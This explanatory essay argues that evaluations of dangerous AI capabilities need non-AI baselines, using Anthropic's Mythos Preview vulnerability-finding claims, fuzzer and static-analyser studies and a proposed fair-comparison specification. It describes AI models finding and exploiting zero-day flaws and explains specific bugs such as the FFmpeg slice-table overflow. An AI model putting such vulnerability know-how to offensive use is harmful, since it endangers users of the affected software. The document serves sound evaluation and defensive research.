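# Non-AI baselines in evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities: hacking, biology and persuasion

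## What is a non-AI baseline, and why does a claim of danger need one?

A non-AI baseline is the result that people or tools achieve on a task without the AI system being tested or any similar one. Researchers need such baselines to test whether an AI model is dangerously capable, especially in hacking, biology and persuasion. A claim of danger is implicitly a comparison, because a model adds danger to the extent that it lets people do harm they could not otherwise do, or do it more cheaply, quickly or often. People already had other means, such as software that finds security flaws, search engines, professional hackers and political campaigns.

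In April 2026, a dispute centred on the lack of such a comparison. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, and gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are previously unknown security flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. On 12 April the British newspaper The Observer printed a reply from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. The institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reproduces a passage in which Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She added that the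 restricted release kept outside experts from checking the claims.

Khlaaf was right about the tools. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview mainly with Anthropic's own earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also pointed to a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that every human reviewer and every fuzzer (a program that feeds another program many generated inputs and watches for crashes) had missed. That is suggestive, but it is one flaw, picked after the fact. They did not report running a fuzzer and the model on the same code with the same budget and counting what each found.

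### What rests on these tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what severe harm a model could do, or help a person do, if somebody wanted it to. Ordinary safety tests measure other things, such as truthfulness or whether a model refuses improper requests. Some evaluators ask the model about hazardous knowledge, some give it realistic tasks to carry out alone, and some use "red teams", testers who try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such evaluations, criticises the existing ones because each covers one company's models or one capability, or yields results that cannot be combined into a single profile.

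AI companies act on evaluation results. Their published safety frameworks contain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as if-then commitments, under which a company takes a set step if a model reaches a set level of capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of twelve published policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Legislation such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly requires such frameworks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), better test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model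 would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons.

Several thresholds include a baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the companies' wording for hacking side by side. Amazon's threshold requires a material gain "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The start-up Magic set one of its thresholds at a model that cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. One of Meta's scenarios is the automated discovery, at well below the black-market price, of flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Checking a model against Amazon's threshold requires testing the public tools, and checking it against Magic's requires knowing what the expert spends today. Anthropic's policy, in the version the paper quotes, refers to a model that can "significantly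 enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks, but does not state the baseline for measuring the enhancement.

### Three baselines for three questions

A conventional tool is the right baseline when an evaluator wants to know whether a model finds anything that existing automation misses. In hacking, that means a fuzzer or a static analyser (a program that searches source code for bug patterns without running it). Attackers have had such tools for many years, some of them free, so a model that finds only what a fuzzer would have found gives them little. In persuasion, the nearest equivalent is an ordinary campaign of leaflets, advertisements and mass mailings.

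Testing whether a model enables more people to do a task requires a different baseline, a person with ordinary resources. This person usually has no specialist training and may use websites and search engines but no AI model. In an experiment, a group of such people is called an internet-only control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of chemical, biological and cyber risks typically use this baseline, though sometimes only implicitly.

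Comparing a model with a skilled professional, such as a virologist or a penetration tester (a hacker whom companies hire to attack their own systems), tests whether the model performs at a level that used to require scarce experts. This is the most impressive comparison for a model to win, and the easiest to overinterpret. A model can match a professional's answers and still add little to what a novice achieves if the novice cannot use them.

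Anthropic's article on biological risk uses both human baselines, experts and people with only the internet. Within a year, Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. In a trial that gave people up to two days to write a plan on paper, those with access to Claude scored much higher than an internet-only control group. But in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants and basic procedures, Anthropic saw no evidence that access to the model helped, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. These results do not contradict one another, because the tasks and models differed as well as the baselines, but someone who saw only the expert comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion about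 the pilot.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study of people using a model have at least three arms: people working with their usual tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. If people working with the model do no better than the model alone, they may merely be passing on its output.

### Uplift, marginal risk and active controls

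Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to an AI model and what people achieve without it. Marginal risk, a broader idea, became prominent in the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Critics of open release pointed out that such models could describe dangerous pathogens accurately, and defenders answered that accurate descriptions were already on the internet.

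In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open models bring relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. They set out six steps for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They found the analysis incomplete in six of seven published studies of misuse. In their own preliminary assessment, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, where fuzzers had long existed, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Their judgment about software flaws applies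 to the models of early 2024. The problem with method persisted in November 2026, when *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observed that most evaluations do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

Unlike uplift, marginal risk takes defences into account. A model might help novices write far better fraudulent emails, which is uplift, but add little marginal risk if spam filters stop the emails anyway.

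Persuasion experiments often need another kind of comparison group, called an active control. People in this group do a similar but neutral activity, such as chatting with an AI model about an unrelated subject, while the others chat with one that argues for a political position. Both groups spend the same time in conversation and answer the same questions afterwards, so a difference in their opinions comes from the argument rather than from taking part. This comparison shows whether the AI persuades people at all, but to find out whether a human canvasser would have done better, the experimenter also needs a group that talks to canvassers.

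### Why an earlier AI model is not a substitute

Kapoor and colleagues left the reference point open, so it can be another AI model. Comparing models on the same test with the same set-up shows how fast capability is growing, as the Firefox figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview do. But it doesn't show how either model compares with human professionals. A jump from 2 exploits to 181 could mean that AI has overtaken every professional in the field, or only that it has drawn level with a competent one.

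In a release decision, the same comparison can err the other way. A new model is often only a little more capable than its rivals, so its marginal risk looks small, and so does that of the next model compared with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the total risk from AI could grow exponentially this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers who rely on marginal risk share no common baseline. A non-AI baseline, such as a fuzzer or a person with a search engine, stays roughly the same from one model release to the next.

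### Three times, or four percentage points

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a task without an AI model and 20 succeed, and that another 1,000 attempt it with one and 60 succeed. The success rate has tripled from 2% to 6%, a rise of four percentage points. Either description can mislead by itself. The rate would also triple if it rose from 0.02% to 0.06%, which is less than one extra success per thousand attempts. And few people would call a rise from 50% to 54% a new ability, though it is also four percentage points.

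Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone, so that 1 means no change. It has no unit, so they can compare it across very different tasks. When people alone score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But a zero in a small study may be due to chance. If none of ten people succeeds without the model and one of ten succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite because of one person. High baselines, in contrast, limit how large the ratio can be. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that studies should be large enough to detect, but a success rate that starts above 20% cannot rise fivefold.

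*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The absolute increase is the better guide to how much harm to expect, but the ratio of success rates with and without the model better shows how much of the result depends on the model. If evaluators report both success rates and the size of each group, readers can calculate both measures.

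### What counts as a false positive

Khlaaf's other complaint was about errors, and the terms for them are confusing. A model might examine many pieces of code, some with a flaw and some without. Each piece falls into one of four cells, and the letters stand for the number of pieces in each.

| | There is a flaw | There is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports a flaw** | A (correct finding) | B (false alarm) |
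| **Model reports nothing** | C (missed flaw) | D (rightly passed over) |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real (A / (A + B)). Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports (A / (A + C)). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags (B / (B + D)). The share of reports that turn out to be wrong is B / (A + B), or one minus precision, though people often call this the false positive rate too. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses the term strictly, for the proportion of human-written texts that AI-text detection software flags.

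Anthropic did publish some data for the top row of the table. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, which a crash oracle can confirm automatically, and they had found no false alarms in FFmpeg. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings, a precision of 90.6%. Neither result includes D, the sound code that was correctly left unflagged, so neither gives a false positive rate. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie explained that this gap matters because other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has already been fixed. C, the number of real flaws missed, is even harder to determine, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a browser contains.

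### The case for looking at absolute capability

Someone who accepts all of this might still think Khlaaf's demand misses what is alarming about such a model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete working exploit in the morning. A thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. A good professional could perhaps have done the same work, but professionals are few, they need time, and most would refuse to help a criminal, whereas many copies of a model can work at once for anyone who has access. Anthropic argues for caution on the grounds that a similar model without safeguards would make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used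 an AI coding agent in 2025 to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. Such a campaign can be a new problem even if an expert would already know how to do each step.

The time that comparisons take is also a reason to act before they are finished. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that large studies with human participants can take months while models advance from week to week, and they argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A company that holds a model back before the comparisons are finished may be acting sensibly. Schneier and Lie complained about missing data but still took Anthropic's decision as evidence of seriousness.

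But "cheap", "fast" and "available to many" are comparisons too. The $20,000 is small compared with the fees of a team of consultants, but may not be compared with the cost of running a fuzzer on spare machines. Fuzzers also made bug-hunting cheap and automatic for everyone. Carlini and colleagues recall the fear that fuzzers would help attackers, which they did, and note that fuzzers are now a critical part of defence. The argument from scale is therefore a good reason to measure cost, time and the number of people who can do the task, both with and without AI. It justifies skipping a baseline only where the danger has no earlier version. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a similar distinction, treating marginal risk as usually the better measure for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for those it would create, such as an AI system that goes rogue.

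## How do fuzzers and static analysers find bugs, and how well do they do it?

Fuzzers and static analysers are the main automatic tools for finding security flaws, so they are the first baselines to try when a company reports that its AI model can find such flaws. Most research on both concerns memory errors in C and C++, programming languages that let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved. Such errors account for more than 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and in Apple's and Google's operating systems, according to *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025).

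### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers follow a loop that Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out:

1. The fuzzer starts with a collection of seeds, which are example inputs such as small image files.
2. It picks one input and mutates it, for instance by flipping bits or replacing bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches of the code the program took.
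4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to investigate. Then it returns to step 2 until the time runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 make the fuzzer "coverage-guided". A simpler fuzzer, which records only crashes, cannot build on an input that got partway to a bug.

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that writes one byte too many may only change a neighbouring value and keep running. Developers therefore add a crash oracle such as AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses while the program runs and stops it at an illegal one. False alarms are rare because the error has actually happened. A person still has to find the cause and work out whether an attacker could use it.

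Fuzzing also needs a harness, a small piece of code that takes the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to the part of the program under test. A software library doesn't run by itself, so the harness has to call it. For an encryption library, the harness might have to create a key and open a connection before it can pass on any data. The fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that no harness reaches. Writing a harness takes time and knowledge of the project, though AI systems can now do some of this work.

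### How a static analyser works

The simplest static analysers match text. Flawfinder, for example, looks for calls to C functions that programmers often misuse, and reports safe calls along with dangerous ones. More advanced tools, such as GitHub's CodeQL, build a model of how data moves through the program.

One common technique is taint analysis. The analyser marks data as tainted when it enters from outside the program, for example from a file or a web form. It then follows the data through the program and reports a possible flaw if the data reaches a place where it could do harm, such as a database query or a memory copy, without passing a suitable check.

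A real program has too many possible paths and values to track exactly, so analysers approximate. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, gives the example of an analyser that treats a whole array as tainted once the program has stored one tainted value in it. If the program later uses a harmless value from that array, the analyser raises a false alarm. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes another common false alarm, a warning about a database query whose input the program has already made safe. Designers mostly accept false alarms because they would rather report too much than miss a real flaw.

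### One bug, both methods

A made-up image viewer reads files in which the first byte is a version number, the second is a flag, and the third is the length of a comment. If the version is 2, the viewer checks the flag, and if the flag is 7, it copies the comment into a 64-byte space. The programmer forgot to check the length, so a 200-byte comment overwrites other memory.

Suppose the fuzzer's only seed is a version 1 file. A blind guess at the first two bytes, the version and the flag, is right once in 65,536 tries. But when a mutation sets the version to 2, the viewer takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the file and then has only the flag left to find. If it changed only the byte that mattered each time, it would need about 512 tries, 256 for the version and 256 for the flag. After that, three-quarters of the possible length values are too large, and AddressSanitizer stops the viewer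 as soon as a long enough comment overflows. A real fuzzer wastes many tries on other bytes, but coverage helps it in the same way.

The static analyser traces the length from the file to the copy, finds no comparison with 64, and reports the line. It needs no seed or harness, but it doesn't produce a file that triggers the error, so a person has to check the report.

Suppose the programmer fixes the bug by making a separate loading function reject any file whose comment is longer than 64 bytes. The fuzzer will find no crash, but an analyser that examines each function by itself will still report the copy, giving a false alarm.

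The fuzzer would almost never find the bug if the original, unfixed viewer accepted only files ending in a correct four-byte checksum. Nearly every mutation would make the checksum wrong, and a random guess would correct it about once in four billion tries. A developer could remove the check for the test to let the fuzzer through. The static analyser would still report the same line, even with the check in place.

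Fuzzers also miss flaws that break no rule the oracle can check, such as a website showing one customer another customer's invoices, which doesn't cause a crash. They test only the version of the program that is running, so none of the fuzzers in Hassler and colleagues' study, which ran on 64-bit machines, triggered a PHP bug that occurs only on 32-bit systems. Static analysers can in principle find both kinds of bug if someone has written a suitable rule. They do badly when an error depends on a long sequence of events, such as a program releasing a piece of memory and using it again much later, or when a project mixes languages. For example, about 30% of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, consists of Perl scripts that prepare its C code.

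### The 2025 comparison on the same programs

Hassler and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of tool. They used Magma, a set of 112 publicly known bugs that its developers had put back into newer versions of seven open-source programs. They ran each of 13 fuzzers ten times for 48 hours, and ran five static analysers with all their security rules switched on. Built-in markers showed whether a fuzzer had triggered a bug. They credited an analyser with finding a bug if it reported a similar type of flaw in the right function.

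By this measure, the best fuzzer and the best static analyser found similar numbers of bugs. AFL++ found 37 in at least one of its ten runs, and CodeQL found 31. The two methods found mostly different bugs. The fuzzers found 33 that the analysers missed, the analysers found 30 that the fuzzers missed, both found 10, and neither found the remaining 39.

Two of the researchers then read the 424 static reports that fell in the functions with the inserted bugs, and judged that only 35 would lead a reviewer to the bug. Counting only those 35, the analysers' combined total dropped from 40 bugs to 12, and CodeQL's from 31 to 8. So the near-tie between AFL++ and CodeQL came mostly from the generous scoring. The fuzzers' scores may be somewhat generous too, because Magma's markers act as a perfect crash oracle and real oracles are imperfect.

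By the stricter count, the 18 tools together found at most 55 of the 112 bugs, and AFL++ by itself missed 75. In some of the programs the fuzzers never reached the faulty code, while in others they reached it many times without hitting the values that trigger the error. Given how many bugs were missed, it is not surprising that fuzzers had also missed the FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic highlighted.

Electricity for AFL++ cost about 58.5 cents per bug, against 0.4 cents for CodeQL under the generous scoring. The time people spend checking reports matters far more. The analysers produced about 44,000 reports, and only 0.24% of CodeQL's matched a known bug. Labelling the 424 reports took about twenty hours, so at that pace one person would need about 2,000 hours to label all 44,000, roughly a year of full-time work. A sensible developer would switch off the noisiest rules first. Turning off just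 CodeQL's arithmetic rules would have more than halved its reports and lost few real bugs.

These costs are for known bugs, some of which earlier tools may have helped to find. New bugs are harder to find in code that developers already fuzz, and a linear increase in the number of bugs found tends to require an exponential increase in fuzzing. Of 57 critical open-source projects that Hassler and colleagues checked, 29 already used fuzzing. A fuzzer that finds nothing new in such a project in two days may have found many bugs there in earlier years.

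### How often static analysers are wrong

Hassler and colleagues could not calculate a false positive rate because nobody knows how many of the other reports point to real, undiscovered bugs. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) came closer in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* by testing three analysers on 20,000 pieces of C and C++ code, half from just before a security fix and half from just after. They counted a case as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning in the files that the fix changed.

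| Tool (release year) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (2026) | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Infer (2024) | 10.2% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| Infer (2026) | 8.5% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

Except for the 2024 version of Meta's Infer, the analysers flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code, so they distinguished the two about as well as random guessing would. The precision of about 49% is also higher than it would be in practice, because half the cases were vulnerable by design. If one case in a hundred were vulnerable and CodeQL's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

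Some of these false positives may point to real bugs, since repaired code can contain other bugs. But some correct flags are also correct only by luck. In cases the researchers chose to inspect closely because scores had fallen sharply, only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings included a line that the fix had changed.

The 2026 version of CodeQL flagged 1,356 more vulnerable cases than the 2021 version, but it also flagged 1,376 more repaired ones. Counting only the vulnerable cases would therefore overstate its improvement.

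Other studies found similar results. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner found that analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities. The true miss rates may be higher, because the study used the same generous scoring method that Hassler and colleagues later took from it. For the newer language Rust, *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) found that several tools missed more than 94% of 320 known vulnerabilities. It also reported an average "false positive rate" of 80.3%, apparently meaning the share of reports that were wrong.

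Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic published no false-positive rates also applies to much of this field. Of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, 43 reported precision, 39 reported recall and only 9 reported a false-positive rate. Most showed only that the tool could find some bugs.

### What fuzzing researchers learned about fair comparison

Fuzzing papers usually claim that a new fuzzer beats an old one, which is the same kind of claim as saying that an AI model beats a fuzzer. Klees and colleagues examined 32 of these papers and found a problem in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 processor hours to compare AFL, a popular fuzzer, with an improved version called AFLFast, and showed that each common shortcut in evaluation could lead to a wrong conclusion.

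One shortcut was to run each fuzzer once. Fuzzing is random, so comparing single runs can give the wrong ranking. On a program called nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

The choice of seeds, the files a fuzzer starts from, mattered as much. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found far more crashes in nm than AFL did, but starting from one small valid file, their median crash counts were 24 and 23. With another set of seeds, AFLFast was ahead after six hours but AFL was ahead after 24 hours. Klees and colleagues therefore recommended using several kinds of seed, running each trial for at least 24 hours, and applying a statistical test to many repeated trials (they used 30).

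Counting crashes was the worst shortcut for measuring how many bugs a fuzzer finds, because one bug can crash a program in thousands of ways and the usual deduplication software catches few duplicates. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 supposedly unique crashes in one program to nine bug fixes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), 7.3 million crashing inputs came from 3,421 bugs. A reliable count needs programs whose bugs are already known, and *Magma* (2020) supplied a set of these for fuzzing research.

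Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 newer papers and found that many researchers still ignored the advice. Of those papers, 63% used no statistical test and 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. Too few trials can make a test useless. If two fuzzers run three times each and every result from one beats every result from the other, the difference is still not significant on a standard rank test, because two equally good fuzzers would split this cleanly, in either direction, 10% of the time.

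Comparing a new fuzzer with a weak baseline can also make it look better than it is. FuzzJIT's developers reported that it covered up to 33% more code than another fuzzer, Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues reran the comparison, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less. They suspected that the original test had used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. In other papers, the new fuzzer had extra processors, better seeds or preparation time that wasn't counted.

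They also checked 339 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that researchers had cited as proof of success. Only 43% were valid flaws that the software's maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged. Maintainers had ignored another 20%, some of them in projects abandoned years earlier. A long list of CVEs is therefore weak evidence that a tool or model finds bugs that matter.

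Marcel Böhme of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy has since questioned whether even a careful contest is enough. In a 2025 keynote, *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress. Or Are They?*, he presented a study of ten fuzzers on 24 programs, in which the fuzzer that covered the most code did not always find the most bugs. That supports counting bugs directly. But his 2026 keynote, *Adversarial Benchmarking*, reports that bug counts are so noisy that code coverage on one set of programs often predicts the bug ranking on another set better than the bug counts do. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change the order. Böhme proposes looking for the conditions in which a tool fails and drawing a "map of effectiveness" instead of naming one winner, because the winner can depend on the benchmark's programs. For example, if the programs in Google's FuzzBench benchmark were smaller,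 a fuzzer called LibFuzzer would beat all the others.

Each view seems right for a different purpose. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to count bugs, because attackers exploit bugs, not coverage, but they need to test many targets and report a realistic margin of error.

### A specification for a fair tool baseline

These rules were made for contests between similar tools. Comparing a language model with a fuzzer needs a few additions, mainly because the model costs money in a different way and its reports may need more checking. A fair test would meet these conditions:

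1. The evaluator runs current versions of both a strong fuzzer and a strong static analyser, and reports which bugs each one found. AFL++ and CodeQL are reasonable choices, since AFL++ found 37 of the 43 bugs that any fuzzer found in the 2025 comparison. Beating only one kind of tool leaves open whether the other would have found the same bugs.
2. The model and the tools work on the same versions of the same programs, which the evaluator picks before seeing any results. Some programs contain known bugs, so that recall can be calculated. Some of these bugs should be unpublished, because a model may have read about public ones in its training data.
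3. A competent person sets up the tools, with good harnesses and with seeds that the model can use too. The report gives the hours this took, and the hours spent on the model's prompts and supporting software.
4. Each fuzzer and the model run at least ten times on each program, with at least 24 hours for each fuzzing run. The report gives the spread of results, a statistical test and the size of the difference.
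5. The budgets match in money as well as in time. A day on one processor costs very little, while a day of heavy use of a large model can cost thousands of dollars, so equal time alone favours the model. A graph of bugs found against money spent would show both.
6. People who don't know which system produced a finding decide whether it is real, and count separate causes instead of crashes or reports. The same strict standard applies to all, since a looser one nearly quadrupled CodeQL's score.
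7. All the systems also examine repaired versions of the code, to show how often they report a bug that is no longer there.
8. The report lists failed and incomplete runs. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), the benchmark held 213 Java vulnerabilities, but only 167 vulnerable project versions built successfully and produced CodeQL reports. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, 79% of Semgrep's cases showed parsing or time-limit problems even though every run claimed success.
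9. The report describes the programs and types of bug on which the tools beat the model.

Few evaluators will meet all nine conditions. If money is short, the ones to keep are the strong, current tools, the shared targets and the strict count of separate bugs, because breaking any of these can reverse the result. Running fewer trials mostly makes the result less certain, and evaluators can report that uncertainty.

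## Do language models find vulnerabilities that conventional tools miss?

Language models have found vulnerabilities that conventional tools missed, including old flaws in code that developers had fuzzed for years. In a controlled test on Java programs, a system built around a model triggered about five times as many flaws as a fuzzer that cost slightly more to run. The best results in that test came from using a model and a fuzzer together. But most published results come from tests that included no conventional tool.

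### Mythos Preview on 7,000 fuzzing targets

Anthropic's broadest bug-finding test of Mythos Preview used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has continuously fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand of these projects. They graded the worst crash the model produced on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over what the program does next (tier 5).

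| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many low-tier crashes as either older model, and all ten tier 5 results were on fully patched software. The 595 crashes may come from fewer than 595 bugs, because several entry points in one project can lead to the same faulty function.

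The test compared three Claude models but didn't include a fuzzer. Adding one would have been fairly easy, because an OSS-Fuzz entry point is a ready-made harness. The table doesn't show how many of the 595 crashes a fuzzer such as AFL++ would have produced for the same money.

To look for new flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies then started with the most promising ones. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to check the guess and wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the problem. A final copy discarded reports that were correct but trivial. The model could also use a debugger, and AddressSanitizer, another conventional tool, confirmed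 the memory errors.

### The flaw in FFmpeg

The best-known result of that search is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which shows why fuzzers can't find some bugs. H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices made up of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. While decoding a block, FFmpeg sometimes needs to know whether a neighboring block belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table of every block's slice number.

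Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first sets every entry to 65,535, which means "no slice here yet". But nothing limits the number of slices, so a frame with 65,536 of them has a real slice numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory.

An ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and random changes to a file will almost never produce 65,536 valid ones. Coverage feedback doesn't help either. In the image viewer example, the right version number opens a new branch, but here the ten-thousandth slice runs the same code as the tenth, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer. To find the bug, someone reading the code only has to notice that one number has two meanings.

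The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues see its survival as a sign that language models differ qualitatively from earlier methods. The claim is convincing for this type of bug, because reasoning about the code revealed a flaw that coverage feedback gave no help in finding. The researchers don't rate the flaw as critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes out of bounds and would probably struggle to turn that into a working exploit.

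Their claim also covers only fuzzers and human reviewers, not static analysers. One of these might have warned that FFmpeg stores a number in a space that may be too small for it, but such conversions are common and mostly harmless, so a reviewer could easily have ignored the warning.

The oldest flaw they describe is similar. It is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. To trigger it, the attacker needs a number that meets two seemingly contradictory conditions, which is possible only because the arithmetic overflows.

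### The 271 fixes in Firefox 150

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported a much larger count, and Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes its figures. A scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified.

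Mozilla interpreted this as the end of a long-standing gap between computers and elite human researchers. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, mostly by reasoning through the source code, and that computers had been completely incapable of this a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

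These 271 fixes are better evidence than a single flaw picked after the fact, because the maintainers of heavily tested software judged every one worth fixing. But the total doesn't show how many of the bugs a fuzzer could have reached.

Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, raised other objections. One asked how many false alarms Mozilla had discarded to get to 271. Another noted that nobody had run Opus 4.6 with the same set-up on the same version of Firefox. The rise from 22 to 271 may therefore partly reflect the effort of a team that had been working "around the clock" since February. A third reader replied that Mozilla's engineers were improving a browser, not writing a research paper. That is a fair defence of Mozilla, but the ratio of 271 to 22 still doesn't measure how much the model improved.

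### Do years of earlier fuzzing count as a baseline?

Carlini and colleagues give a reason why an evaluation may not need a separate fuzzer arm. They argue that people have audited these programs so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone, and what remains is hard to find almost by definition. On this view, earlier fuzzing already serves as the baseline, with a far larger budget than an evaluator could afford. OSS-Fuzz alone has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from OSS-Fuzz discoveries.

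If years of fuzzing missed an old flaw in code that a harness reaches, an attacker with an ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed it too. Those years are a harder test than a fresh 24-hour run, and the miss is good evidence when a threshold refers to public tools, as Amazon's does.

The argument is weaker for recent flaws. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. If a developer introduced a flaw three months ago, the model may only have found it sooner than a fuzzer would have. The FFmpeg flaw is far too old for that explanation, but a total such as 271 flaws doesn't show how old each one is.

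It also matters whether anyone had fuzzed the faulty code. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects with simple pattern detectors and a small language model that ranked the suspicious functions. Stronger AI agents and people then checked the candidates and confirmed 187 memory errors. But for the last rounds, the researchers deliberately chose projects mostly outside OSS-Fuzz. Of 1,278 that they checked, only 6 were enrolled. Mature, heavily fuzzed code yielded nothing. A fuzzer might have found many of the 187 errors if someone had run one.

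Larger models do find flaws in heavily fuzzed code. De Wachter and colleagues cite a November 2026 report by OpenAI that a single run of a specialised model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a user gain higher privileges. The kernel has had its own continuous fuzzing for years, so neglect probably doesn't explain such a large count.

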